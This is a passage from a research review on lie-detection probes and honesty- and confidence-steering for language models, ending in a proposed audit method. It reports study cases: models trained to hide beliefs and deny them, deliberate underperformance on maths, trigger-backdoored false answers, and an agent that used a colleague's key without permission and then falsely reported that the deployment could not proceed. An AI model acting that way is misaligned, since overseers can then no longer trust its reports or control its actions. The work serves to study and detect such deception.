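Testing a lie detector requires a model that is known to lie. Researchers often fine-tune a model to hide something, but a model trained to say that the sky is green isn't lying if it has come to believe this or repeats the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be denying, which makes earlier test results hard to interpret.

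They then trained 13 reasoning models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One treats the user as female and hides it. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it uses feminine verb forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replies that it has no information, although it writes in its reasoning that the user is female. Another kind deliberately does badly on maths questions asked in English.

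Cooney and colleagues discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected tasks unlike those in training. The gender models acted on the intended gender in 78% of new cases when built on Qwen 3.6 and 60% when built on Qwen 3.5. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

The table compares the detectors' results on these models with their results on lies the model was prompted to tell. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies classified as honest, so random guessing scores 0.5. All figures are medians.

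| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the cut-off, which was set on ordinary replies and no longer fell between the scores of lies and honest replies. The instruction-pair probe still tended to score lies higher (AUROC 0.75).

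To find out why the detectors failed, Cooney and colleagues reproduced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead of training. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than guessing, so they have trouble with this kind of lie whether it comes from training or a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure on the trained models.

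The judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because it reads the model's reasoning, and the researchers kept only replies whose reasoning revealed the belief. Any such test has a similar problem, because showing that a model secretly holds a belief requires some way of detecting it. The test can therefore include only lies that at least one method can expose.

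All four detectors did better on prompted lies from more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues still conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They think the detectors may be useful alongside other evidence, even when they pick up general misbehaviour instead of lying.

### Probes that follow obedience

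von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on models that were playing a part. They wrote prompts for 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and asked each about 100 yes-or-no questions on which the persona's beliefs conflict with the facts. Three models produced 8,916 replies. A reply counted as a lie if it contradicted what the same model consistently answers as an ordinary assistant, even if it fitted the persona perfectly.

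In the simpler test, true replies come from the assistant prompt and false ones from the persona prompt, so a probe can succeed by telling the two prompts apart. In the harder test, both kinds of reply follow the persona prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, including those for a version of the truth probe that the researchers adapted to chat.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
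|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Truth, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pair | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column comes from a test in which the correct answer breaks the prompt's instructions and a wrong answer follows them. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe almost always scored the wrong answer as more truthful. All but one of the existing probes did worse than guessing on this test, and the exception ranked replies backwards in the simpler persona test. Chat models learn to be honest and to follow instructions, so honesty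 and obedience usually occur together in a probe's training data.

The researchers trained the new probe on the same kind of factual statements, plus questions where the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. The probe also passed two other tests, one where the false answer was the more likely text and one where it matched what a persona privately believed. The researchers designed the training data with these tests in mind, so it is unsurprising that the probe passed them, but it also did best on the personas.

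Probes probably confuse other properties with truth too. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both replies followed the persona prompt.

### False claims not to know

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four models. It defines a model's belief as whatever the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. One of its seven datasets comes close to the problem of misstated certainty. The model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and a reply counts as a lie if the model denies knowing something it has already been shown to know.

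Such a denial is an extreme understatement of confidence, and steering can produce one, as in Ji and colleagues' Grand National example.

Detectors have particular trouble with these denials. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's instruction-pair probe has an AUROC of 0.12 on them for Llama-3.3-70B, so it usually scores honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer usually scores the lies as more deceptive, but it flags none of them at the benchmark's cut-off. A judge can't catch the lies from the transcript either, because the same words would be honest from a model that didn't know the answer.

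High scores on this dataset can also mislead. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowing gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore made a stricter test using only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. At least in Llama and Qwen, directions made by contrasting deceptive with honest role-play did no better than random directions at telling these lies from the honest replies.

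The researchers then built a direction for this kind of lie. They took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question they wrote the same denial into the model's reply and recorded its activations. They then averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. Since the reply is always the same, the direction can't come from its wording. The direction separated lies from identical honest denials clearly in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth.

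This is encouraging for detecting dishonest hedges, because whether "I'm not sure" is honest also depends only on the model's internal state. But the direction separates questions that a model can answer from questions nobody can, and telling a confidence of 0.9 from one of 0.6 is harder. The questions in the two sets also differ in topic and form.

Catching many lies with few false alarms is even harder. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, using cut-offs that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each dataset. None of the detectors caught at least half of the lies on any model.

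Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether adding examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the usual training data would improve lie-detection probes. They evaluated the probes on four parts of Liars' Bench. The best kind of training example depended on the test set and the layer. Averaged over the four test sets, omissions worked best at the shallower of two layers and exaggerations at the deeper one. Mixing all three kinds was not the best choice for any test set.

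On the denials of knowledge, five types of probe in Mistral-Small-24B had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19. These probes had been trained on more direct lies, and they usually rated the denials as more honest than the honest answers. A probe trained on half of the denials dataset and tested on the other half reached about 0.95, so the activations do contain enough information to recognize these lies.

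### One detector or several?

Natarajan and colleagues argue that no single probe will work for every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, largely regardless of the topic.

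They then wrote separate pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, bluffing and exaggeration. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets. The single probe that did best on separate validation data averaged 0.721, and choosing the best specialized probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797.

The last figure is too optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe by its results on the test set. To check whether such a choice held up on other data, they split each test set in two and picked the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice among the 16.

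They also made artificial test sets, each containing a known kind of deception. The specialized probe beat the standard one on its own kind of deception in 12 of 16 cases, but ranked among the top three probes in only 8. The probes seem to overlap considerably in what they detect. For example, the exaggeration probe's scores were strongly correlated with those from the probes for evasion and white lies, so a high score would not identify exaggeration in particular.

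One example from Natarajan and colleagues shows how an intention can cause a probe to misclassify a reply. The model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and was asked whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged its truthful reply as deceptive, but a probe built from instructions about outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may flag the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

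### A believed claim with the wrong certainty

Suppose a model names the correct city in 14 of 20 runs, so its internal confidence is 0.7. Steering makes it write "It is certainly that city." The claim is true and is the model's best guess, so the reply is not a lie by Cooney and colleagues' definition, but it expresses much more certainty than the model has.

None of these evaluations tested a reply like this one, so the predictions below are inferred from how the detectors work. A truth probe should pass the reply, because the city is correct. An instruction-pair probe detects the effects of being told to deceive, and nobody told the model to do so. When asked "Did you lie?", the model could reasonably answer "no", since it got the city right. A judge has the best chance of flagging the reply, but only if the reply includes written reasoning with doubts that conflict with the word "certainly".

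However, if the model writes "I am 99% sure", that could be a lie if its internal estimate of its confidence is different. Detectors trained on statements about cities and whales were not trained on claims of this kind. The most similar cases in these evaluations are denials of knowledge, and most of the detectors fail on them.

The test sets are little help in checking these predictions. Cooney and colleagues' prompted lies are wrong answers to trivia questions. Von Klinski and colleagues asked for replies that clearly imply yes or no, which leaves little room for degrees of certainty. In the Liars' Bench denials, a model does misstate what it knows, but only by claiming to know nothing.

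Exaggeration is closer to overstated certainty, but Moustafa and colleagues used it to train probes, which they then tested on other kinds of lies. Exaggeration also usually changes the claim itself. If a battery lasts ten hours, "it lasts twenty hours" is false, whereas "it definitely lasts ten hours" is true but may express more certainty than the speaker has. Natarajan and colleagues' artificial datasets for exaggeration and bluffing may contain some overstated certainty, but their labels record whether the model was prompted to deceive in that way, not whether its wording matched its internal confidence.

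A suitable test set would include two versions of each answer that differ only in how confident they sound, with one matching an estimate of the model's confidence and the other not. If a lie detector labels both versions honest, its labels don't show that the model is being honest about its certainty.

### When steering moves the detector's reading

A detector that works on ordinary replies may fail on steered ones, because steering changes the activations it reads. Adding a vector at the layer that a linear probe reads, as in Sanyal and colleagues' experiment, changes the probe's score by α(*w* · *v*) before σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. This shift is the same for lies and honest replies. A shift of −3 lowers a probe output of 0.90 to 0.31, even though the reply is the same. Because every steered reply shifts equally, their order and AUROC stay the same, but they can all end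 up on one side of the cut-off. The effect on a probe that reads a later layer is harder to predict, because the model has processed the altered activation by then.

Some steering vectors also push activations far beyond anything in a detector's training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) includes a method that moves activations to a chosen position along an honesty direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best position was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest replies. That standard deviation is for averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens, so the distance is less extreme for a token than it sounds. A detector trained on ordinary text has no examples that far out, so its output there is an extrapolation.

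Retraining the detector on the altered model may not solve the problem. Cooney and colleagues trained new detectors on each fine-tuned model, and performance still dropped. This is only indirect evidence about steering, because their models were altered by fine-tuning.

Another option is to feed the finished reply through the model without steering. The activations are then more like those the detector was trained on, but they reflect how the unsteered model processes the text and don't show what state the steered model was in when it wrote it. As a similar control, Al Zami and colleagues also ran fine-tuned models' lies through the original model to find out whether a detector was responding to the text or to the fine-tuned model's state.

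### Raising honesty under pressure

These problems don't mean that steering must make a model less honest. Several studies have used steering to try to make models more honest, and two of them tested the result with MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy.

MASK first pressures the model to make a false statement, for instance by giving it a role such as Boeing spokesperson. It then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to elicit the model's belief. A judge assigns a value to each answer, and the score depends on whether the two values match. A model that gives the same wrong answer in both settings is honest but inaccurate, while one that answers correctly in the neutral setting and falsely under pressure is dishonest.

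Herbster and colleagues made their honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which the model had failed at a task, for example by missing a security flaw, and the affected user asked about it. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a final instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They trained a logistic regression to separate the activations of truthful replies from those of deflecting ones, and scaled its weights to length 1 to get the direction $\hat v$.

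They steered with it in three ways. The simplest adds the same vector to every token. The other two first measure how far an activation lies along the direction, $\rho = h \cdot \hat v$, and leave the token alone if this is above the boundary *m* between dishonest and honest replies. Below the boundary, target steering moves the activation to a fixed position *s*:

$$h \leftarrow h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v \qquad \text{if } \rho < m$$

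Mirror steering instead moves it across the boundary in proportion to its distance from it:

$$h \leftarrow h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v \qquad \text{if } \rho < m$$

The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B on MASK and on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

| Method | Honest answers on MASK | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Same vector everywhere | 77.1% | about 69% |
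| Target steering | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror steering | 75.5% | 78.9% |

The most honest setting lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points. Many tokens in ordinary questions also fell below the boundary, so target steering altered text that wasn't dishonest. MASK might not detect this damage, because it compares the model's statements with its beliefs rather than with the facts. Mirror steering scored about six points lower on honesty but kept nearly all of the model's knowledge.

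The same direction worked in settings very different from the training scenarios. In a game where two players must deceive the rest, steering those two towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to as much as 95%. In a Llama model that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, target steering raised the MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%, even though the direction came from the model before it was fine-tuned.

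Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread the steering over many layers. The strength at layer $\ell$ follows a bell curve with centre μ and width σ:

$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ell - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Steering is strongest in the middle layers and very weak in the first and last layers. The table shows MASK honesty, in percent, for four of the seven models tested.

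| Model | No steering | One layer | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | – | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

The spread-out method beat both alternatives in six of the seven models (the paper's conclusion gives five for the comparison with one layer). Steering at one layer reduced honesty in both Qwen models shown. For two models, the researchers also kept the total strength fixed and changed only how they divided it among the layers. The bell curve did better than an equal, random or block-shaped division, so the gain doesn't come only from stronger steering.

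The scores are probably a little too high, because Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported results on the whole benchmark, including that quarter. Even so, the steered models were still dishonest in most cases. Herbster and colleagues achieved much more honesty with a larger model and a different honesty direction.

A steering study that uses MASK should elicit the model's beliefs with steering turned off. If the vector also changes the model's answers to neutral prompts, those answers can come to match its answers under pressure because the stated belief has changed.

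### Good detectors that don't reduce lies

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tried to prevent lies by pushing activations away from the "lie" side of a probe that detects them. They tested this on agents that act through simulated software tools. In one case, an agent deployed code with a colleague's personal key. It then asked for permission as if it hadn't acted yet, was refused, and reported that the deployment could not proceed.

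The researchers trained a linear detector on the agent's activations just before it wrote its report. In Muse-Glimmer-30B, the agent with the most false reports, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.88 on held-out data. Steering against the detector's direction left the share of false reports almost unchanged, at 0.81 compared with 0.79 without steering. At the strongest steering they tried, the share rose from 0.73 to 0.84.

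They built another direction by having the agent write many reports from the same point in an episode. Within each episode, they subtracted the average activation of the lying reports from that of the honest ones, then averaged the differences over 87 episodes. The table shows the share of false reports on new episodes.

| Steering | Episodes | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
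| Honesty direction | 110 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Honesty direction, repeated | 196 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Random direction | 110 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The effect required strong steering, which made the output much longer and sometimes garbled, and the output failed the researchers' preset quality check. When they let other episodes continue after an unauthorized action, the agent lied in different ways, and the same steering didn't help. The share of false reports was 0.48 without steering and 0.60 with it. The researchers tested this kind of steering on fresh episodes in only one model.

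Fayyazi and colleagues point out that the detector and the honesty direction are almost perpendicular (cosine −0.009). That doesn't show that they represent different things, because two versions of the detector trained on different parts of the data were also almost perpendicular (cosine −0.02), although both were trained to detect the same lies.

A more likely explanation is that they made the detector with the kind of formula that Sadeghi and Becker found good for detection but weak for steering. Herbster and colleagues' direction also came from a classifier, but it steered well and lay close to the ordinary difference between two averages. A good detector can therefore be a good steering direction, but researchers have to test detection and steering separately. Clark (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AntiPaSTO* between directions that separate honest from dishonest prompts and directions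 that control what a model does.

### Honesty scores without calibration

None of these three honesty-steering studies reports calibration or whether hedges matched the model's internal confidence. Góral and colleagues measured only honesty on MASK. Fayyazi and colleagues used a judge to sort reports by whether they disclosed, left out or misrepresented what the agent had done. In either study, a truthful report could count as fully honest even if it expressed too much or too little certainty.

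Herbster and colleagues' judge penalised hedging. On its scale from 0 to 100, full disclosure earns at least 90, and good disclosure "with minor hedging" earns 76 to 89. This makes sense for their scenarios, in which the prompt tells the model exactly what it did wrong, so hedging is evasive. But the researchers also used this score to choose the layer and strength of steering, which could favour settings that remove hedges in general, including those that correctly express doubt.

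A direction that makes a model admit a known mistake might therefore also make it name Bournemouth without the "maybe". It might equally make the model more open about its doubts, since admitting uncertainty is also a form of disclosure. Researchers could test this by applying the honesty vectors to questions on which the model's repeated answers vary, and comparing its wording with its internal confidence before and after steering.

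## Testing whether an intervention keeps a model honest

Studies that steer confidence usually measure calibration, and studies that steer honesty measure honesty. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have measured calibration, internal confidence and honesty before and after the same intervention, so nobody has directly tested whether steering can improve a model's calibration at the expense of its honesty.

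Miao and Ungar came closest to testing this. They predicted the model's accuracy on each question from its activations and steered the rating to match. The average distance between rating and accuracy fell from 20.2 to 10.5 points in Llama and from 40.0 to 9.3 in Mistral. But they read the probe only before steering, and they didn't check whether the model acts on the ratings it gives. Li and colleagues placed their probe before the layers they altered so that steering couldn't distort its input, but this also means the probe can't detect any effect of steering on the model's belief.

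An audit in six steps could fill these gaps, mostly with methods that researchers have already used separately.

### 1. Measure internal confidence before steering

Researchers first estimate how confident the unsteered model is in each answer, using at least two methods that rely on different evidence, such as repeated sampling and a probe. They then freeze the probe's weights and test it on questions it wasn't trained on.

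One method of measuring belief isn't enough, because the choice of method can reverse the conclusion. In Miao and Ungar's experiment, the token probability Mistral gave its own answers had an ECE of 73.5 points, almost certainly because it was far too high. If so, it averaged at least 73.5%, and accuracy was at most 26.5%. Mistral's average rating was 64.7 before steering and close to accuracy afterwards. Steering therefore moved the ratings towards the probe's estimate but away from token probability. The gap between the average rating and the average token probability grew from at most 35 points to at least 70. Token probability is probably the worse measure of belief here, since a model that has just written out a solution nearly always gives a high probability to the answer that follows from it.

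Tran found a similar disagreement in conversations. After one follow-up message from the user, ECE fell for stated confidence, rose for the likelihood of the answer, and hardly changed for P(True).

Confidence ratings also vary with the wording of the prompt. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 rate the same answers under equivalent prompts. The ratings moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and for 4% to 9% of answers they crossed a threshold of 0.8. An audit needs to measure this variation without steering, so that nobody mistakes it for an effect of the vector.

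The intervention fails this step if it moves stated confidence further from both estimates by more than the noise. If it moves stated confidence closer to one estimate and further from the other, the result is inconclusive.

Agreement between the estimates still wouldn't prove that they measure belief. An estimate could also predict errors poorly and still measure belief well. In Meyer and colleagues' study, three further samples all repeated the original wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. This makes repeated sampling a weak way to detect errors, but it doesn't show that repeated sampling is a bad measure of belief.

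### 2. Read the probe again after steering

If the vector lowers the model's internal confidence along with its stated confidence, the new statement may be honest. To check, researchers can run the same text through the model with and without the vector, and apply frozen probes at one layer before the point where they add the vector and at several layers after it. The earlier reading can't change when the text is identical, so a difference there means the set-up has an error.

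*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) is a precedent. The researchers trained probes on unsteered activations, steered one layer towards a different belief about a random process, and applied the probes unchanged at least two layers later. They then compared the output with both the original belief and the new one.

Later readings need some care because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. Let *w* be the probe's weights at a later layer, and let *u* and *u′* be the total updates that the layers in between write without and with steering. The change in the probe's score is then

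$$w \cdot h' - w \cdot h = \alpha\,(w \cdot v) + w \cdot (u' - u)$$

The first term would appear even if no later layer responded to the vector, and the second measures how later layers respond. Researchers can calculate the first term in advance and report the two separately.

In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one layer with a probe's weights changed the probe readings there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. A probe reading taken only near that layer would have wrongly suggested a lasting change of belief. Steering a range of layers made the effect last through to the output.

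*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) ruled out steering in the late layers of its video-language models because that would edit the answer directly. A classifier could identify the model's answer from activations in those layers almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.996 or more. An audit of confidence should likewise avoid layers where the upcoming confidence rating can already be read from the activations, since a probe there may detect the rating rather than the belief behind it. The paper also required its frozen probe to reach an AUROC of 0.80 under a changed prompt, and it dropped any set-up that fell short instead of lowering the threshold.

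If the probe reading stays stable while the model's stated confidence moves away from it, the result counts against the intervention. However, the probe may be stable because it measures a representation the model doesn't use. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that a representation can become readable before it has any causal effect.

The probe may also stop working on steered activations. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* handles the equivalent problem in fine-tuned models by remeasuring the frozen probe's AUROC on each altered model. If the AUROC drops sharply under steering, the probe's readings are no longer good evidence of what the model believes. Repeated sampling with the vector switched on provides a second check.

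### 3. Report more than the calibration error

Researchers should report ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and claim-level faithfulness at every steering strength. A lower ECE is little improvement if AUROC or faithfulness also falls. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the strength with the lowest ECE didn't always have the lowest Brier score. Researchers should choose the strength using questions separate from those used to report the results.

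Each study needs to define "faithfulness." Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, define it as how little a reader's belief must change after learning whether the answer was right. On their measure, where lower is better, confident wrong answers scored 2.93 in one comparison and hesitant right answers scored 0.55. This measure compares the model's words with the outcome, so an honest mistake counts as unfaithful. The audit needs a measure that compares the model's words with its internal confidence, and Gani and colleagues showed how strongly the results of that kind of measure can depend on how the confidence is estimated.

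Wrong labels can distort every score that depends on correctness. Meyer and colleagues first marked answers by automatic matching, which gave accuracies of 0.86 and 0.88. After they checked the apparent errors by hand and removed one disputed question, the accuracies were 0.909 and 0.919. When the program marks a correct answer wrong, the model looks overconfident. Tuning steering on such labels will make the model express doubt about correct answers.

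Even with perfect labels, these scores can't show whether the vector changed the model's belief or only its report, so the second step has to be done first.

### 4. Compare with random directions and mark the answers

Researchers should repeat the test with random directions of the same size. If those directions improve calibration about as much, the improvement probably comes from disturbing the model.

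Matching a random control to the intervention's size may not be enough. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which concerns removing personal data from a model's output, uses random controls that leave the text equally coherent. Coherence matters because a garbled reply contains no email addresses and few overconfident claims, whatever the intervention was meant to do.

Someone also has to mark the answers before and after steering, as Vicentino did.

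A vector can pass the comparison with random directions and still be useless for correcting errors. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), steering lowered the log-probability that a diffusion language model gave its chosen answer, while random directions of equal size raised it by a much smaller amount. But the drop was about the same for right answers (0.0014 per unit of strength) and wrong ones (0.0017), and the correct answer became no more likely.

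This step rules out accidental improvements in calibration, but it can't detect dishonesty, because a vector that changes only the wording will pass if it does so very precisely.

### 5. Check whether behaviour follows the words

A model that sincerely reports low confidence should also act less confident. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether self-reports and behavior agree in this way for risk. They steered four open models with the same vectors during risk questionnaires and during two gambling tasks, which they gave separately so that neither could influence the other. The table shows the number of combinations of method, model and test in which the vector had a clear effect, meaning one more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for random directions.

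| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or personalities | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a task | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

The instruction vectors seem to affect both choices and self-reports, but much of their effect on choices came from surface cues such as a preference for larger quantities. Removing these cues left only 32% of that effect. The researchers also combined a vector that moved choices with one that moved self-reports, giving the two opposite signs. In 69% to 89% of these combinations, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while gambling more.

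Risk is not confidence, but the design carries over. One way to give confidence a stake is to offer the model a bet on its answer that pays 1 point if the answer is right and costs *k* points if it is wrong. With confidence *c*, the bet is worth taking when

$$c - k(1 - c) \ge 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c \ge \frac{k}{1+k}$$

At *k* = 3, the model should accept only if its confidence is at least 0.75. Researchers can vary *k* to find the confidence implied by the model's choices, then compare that with the confidence the model states.

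A simpler test is to let the model withhold its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compares how often a model abstains when steered in each direction with how often it abstains without steering. The overall abstention rate can mislead, though, because a model may also abstain on questions it answers correctly. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B each question twice and then let it abstain. It abstained on 94% of the questions it had answered wrong both times, but also on 62% of those it had answered right both times. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models always abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but the difference ranged from 2.8 to 22.4 percentage points. An audit should check whether steering changes that difference.

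Researchers should also score calibration separately for the claims a model acts on. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) tested language models in a game with hidden information. In one set-up, the model made 62 captures with a stated confidence of at least 0.5, and only one was correct. Its Brier score was worse than uniform guessing would have earned, and these captures accounted for 99.3% of the difference.

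The last check is to switch steering off and ask the model about the same answer again. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check using prompts. They showed each model answers it had written under various instructions, including instructions to state a falsehood, in a new conversation without the instruction. The models still reported low belief in the deceptive answers. With steering, a large gap between the original statement and the new rating would count against the intervention.

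Agreement in this check would be weaker evidence, because the unsteered model may be persuaded by the text it is given. Asad and colleagues also tested models trained to answer falsely whenever a certain trigger appears, and some of these models reported high belief in their false answers. Bets and abstention also have limits, because a model may choose badly even when it has a good estimate, and the vector may change its willingness to choose as well as its confidence.

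### 6. Repeat on new topics and long answers

A steering vector that passes an honesty test on trivia questions may fail on other tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues derived vectors from the model's own choices, and these kept only 7% of their effect when moved from one gambling task to the other. Herbster and colleagues improved honesty on MASK most for known facts and facts given in the prompt, and less for statistics.

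The same questions can give different results in another format. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) found that selected features had larger effects on multiple-choice answers than random controls did, but the effects weren't stable when the prompt was reworded or the options were reordered. An intervention fails this step if the model's stated confidence no longer matches its internal confidence after such changes, even if its average calibration on the original questions was excellent.

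Long answers need a score for each claim. Meyer and colleagues tried this with 100 claims from short biographies. The model gave an average confidence of 0.919 to claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.830 to claims it contradicted. However, there were only five contradicted claims, and one of them had a confidence of at least 0.90. An automatic judge had found 20 contradictions, but the researchers checked them by hand and rejected 15. A proper test would need many more false claims and careful labelling.

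Steering can also wear off partway through a long answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes steered models that correct themselves while writing. Disabling 26 features linked to self-correction made the corrections much rarer, while disabling matched random features didn't. Researchers should compare claims from early and late in an answer, because an average over the whole answer could hide a change in how faithfully the model expresses its confidence.

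No list of topics is complete, so passing this step supports a claim only about the kinds of question tested.

### Auditing a model that always says 58%

In the earlier example of 100 questions, steering lowered every rating from 95% to 58%, the model's accuracy. But its internal confidence was 0.9 on 60 answers and 0.1 on the other 40. Suppose the vector acts only when the model writes its rating, and the model's bets follow its internal confidence.

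| Step | Result | Does it catch the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal confidence | Average gap rises from 0.370 to 0.384 | No, the rise is within the noise |
| 2. Probe after steering | Still 0.9 and 0.1 | Partly, it shows that only the report changed |
| 3. Several scores | ECE falls to 0, but AUROC is 0.50 | Yes |
| 4. Random directions and marking | Random vectors don't reproduce the effect, and 58 answers are still right | No |
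| 5. Bets at *k* = 3 | The model accepts 60 bets, though a confidence of 58% calls for refusing all of them | Yes |
| 6. New topic with 30% accuracy | The model still says 58%, so ECE is 0.28 | Yes |

The AUROC in the third step is useful only when compared with other AUROCs. It was also 0.50 before steering, when every rating was 95%, so steering didn't make the ratings less informative. But the model's internal confidence has an AUROC of 0.89, so the ratings leave out much of the information it contains.

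Even cMFG, the faithfulness score that Yona and colleagues use, improves here, from 0.55 to 0.60. This happens because cMFG weights both levels of internal confidence equally, and the ratings on the 40 doubtful answers move closer to internal confidence by more than the other ratings move away from it. A researcher who reported only ECE, the Brier score and cMFG would see all three improve.

The bets provide the clearest evidence about honesty because they contradict the model's stated confidence. If the model refused all the bets, its behaviour would match its stated confidence, and the vector would have changed more than that statement.

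### How readers respond to misplaced hedges

An intervention can also be tested by its effect on readers, who respond to how sure a model sounds. Asad and colleagues showed annotators pairs of deceptive answers, and in 78% of comparisons the annotators were more likely to follow the answer to which the model had reported stronger commitment.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied whether hedges help people reject errors. They showed 210 adults recorded conversations in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle pieces to place. Participants in four of the five groups, including the three compared below, couldn't see the board. After GPT-4.1 replied, they could accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. GPT-4.1 had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

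One group read replies that described the chosen piece precisely. Two other groups read the same descriptions, some with hedges added. For one of these groups, the researchers used the answer key to add hedges only to wrong moves. For the other, they added a hedge whenever GPT-4.1's reported beliefs were spread widely enough over the possible pieces. The table shows how often participants accepted the moves.

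| Move | Without hedges | With hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged from the answer key | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, hedged from the system's own uncertainty | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged from the system's own uncertainty | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, missed by the system's own uncertainty | 56% | 62% |

The drop from 59% to 34% was statistically significant, but the drop from 57% to 41% was not. The last two rows are only descriptive, and the third row is based on only 13 moves. Participants noticed both kinds of hedge. They rated the system's apparent confidence on hedged wrong moves at about 35 out of 100, compared with 86 without hedges.

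The difference is in which moves were hedged. Of the 42 moves hedged because of the system's own uncertainty, 29 (69%) were wrong. Random hedging would have given about 64%, the share of all moves that were wrong. On these moves, the system's reported belief had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. A steering vector that adds the same doubt to every reply would place its hedges no better.

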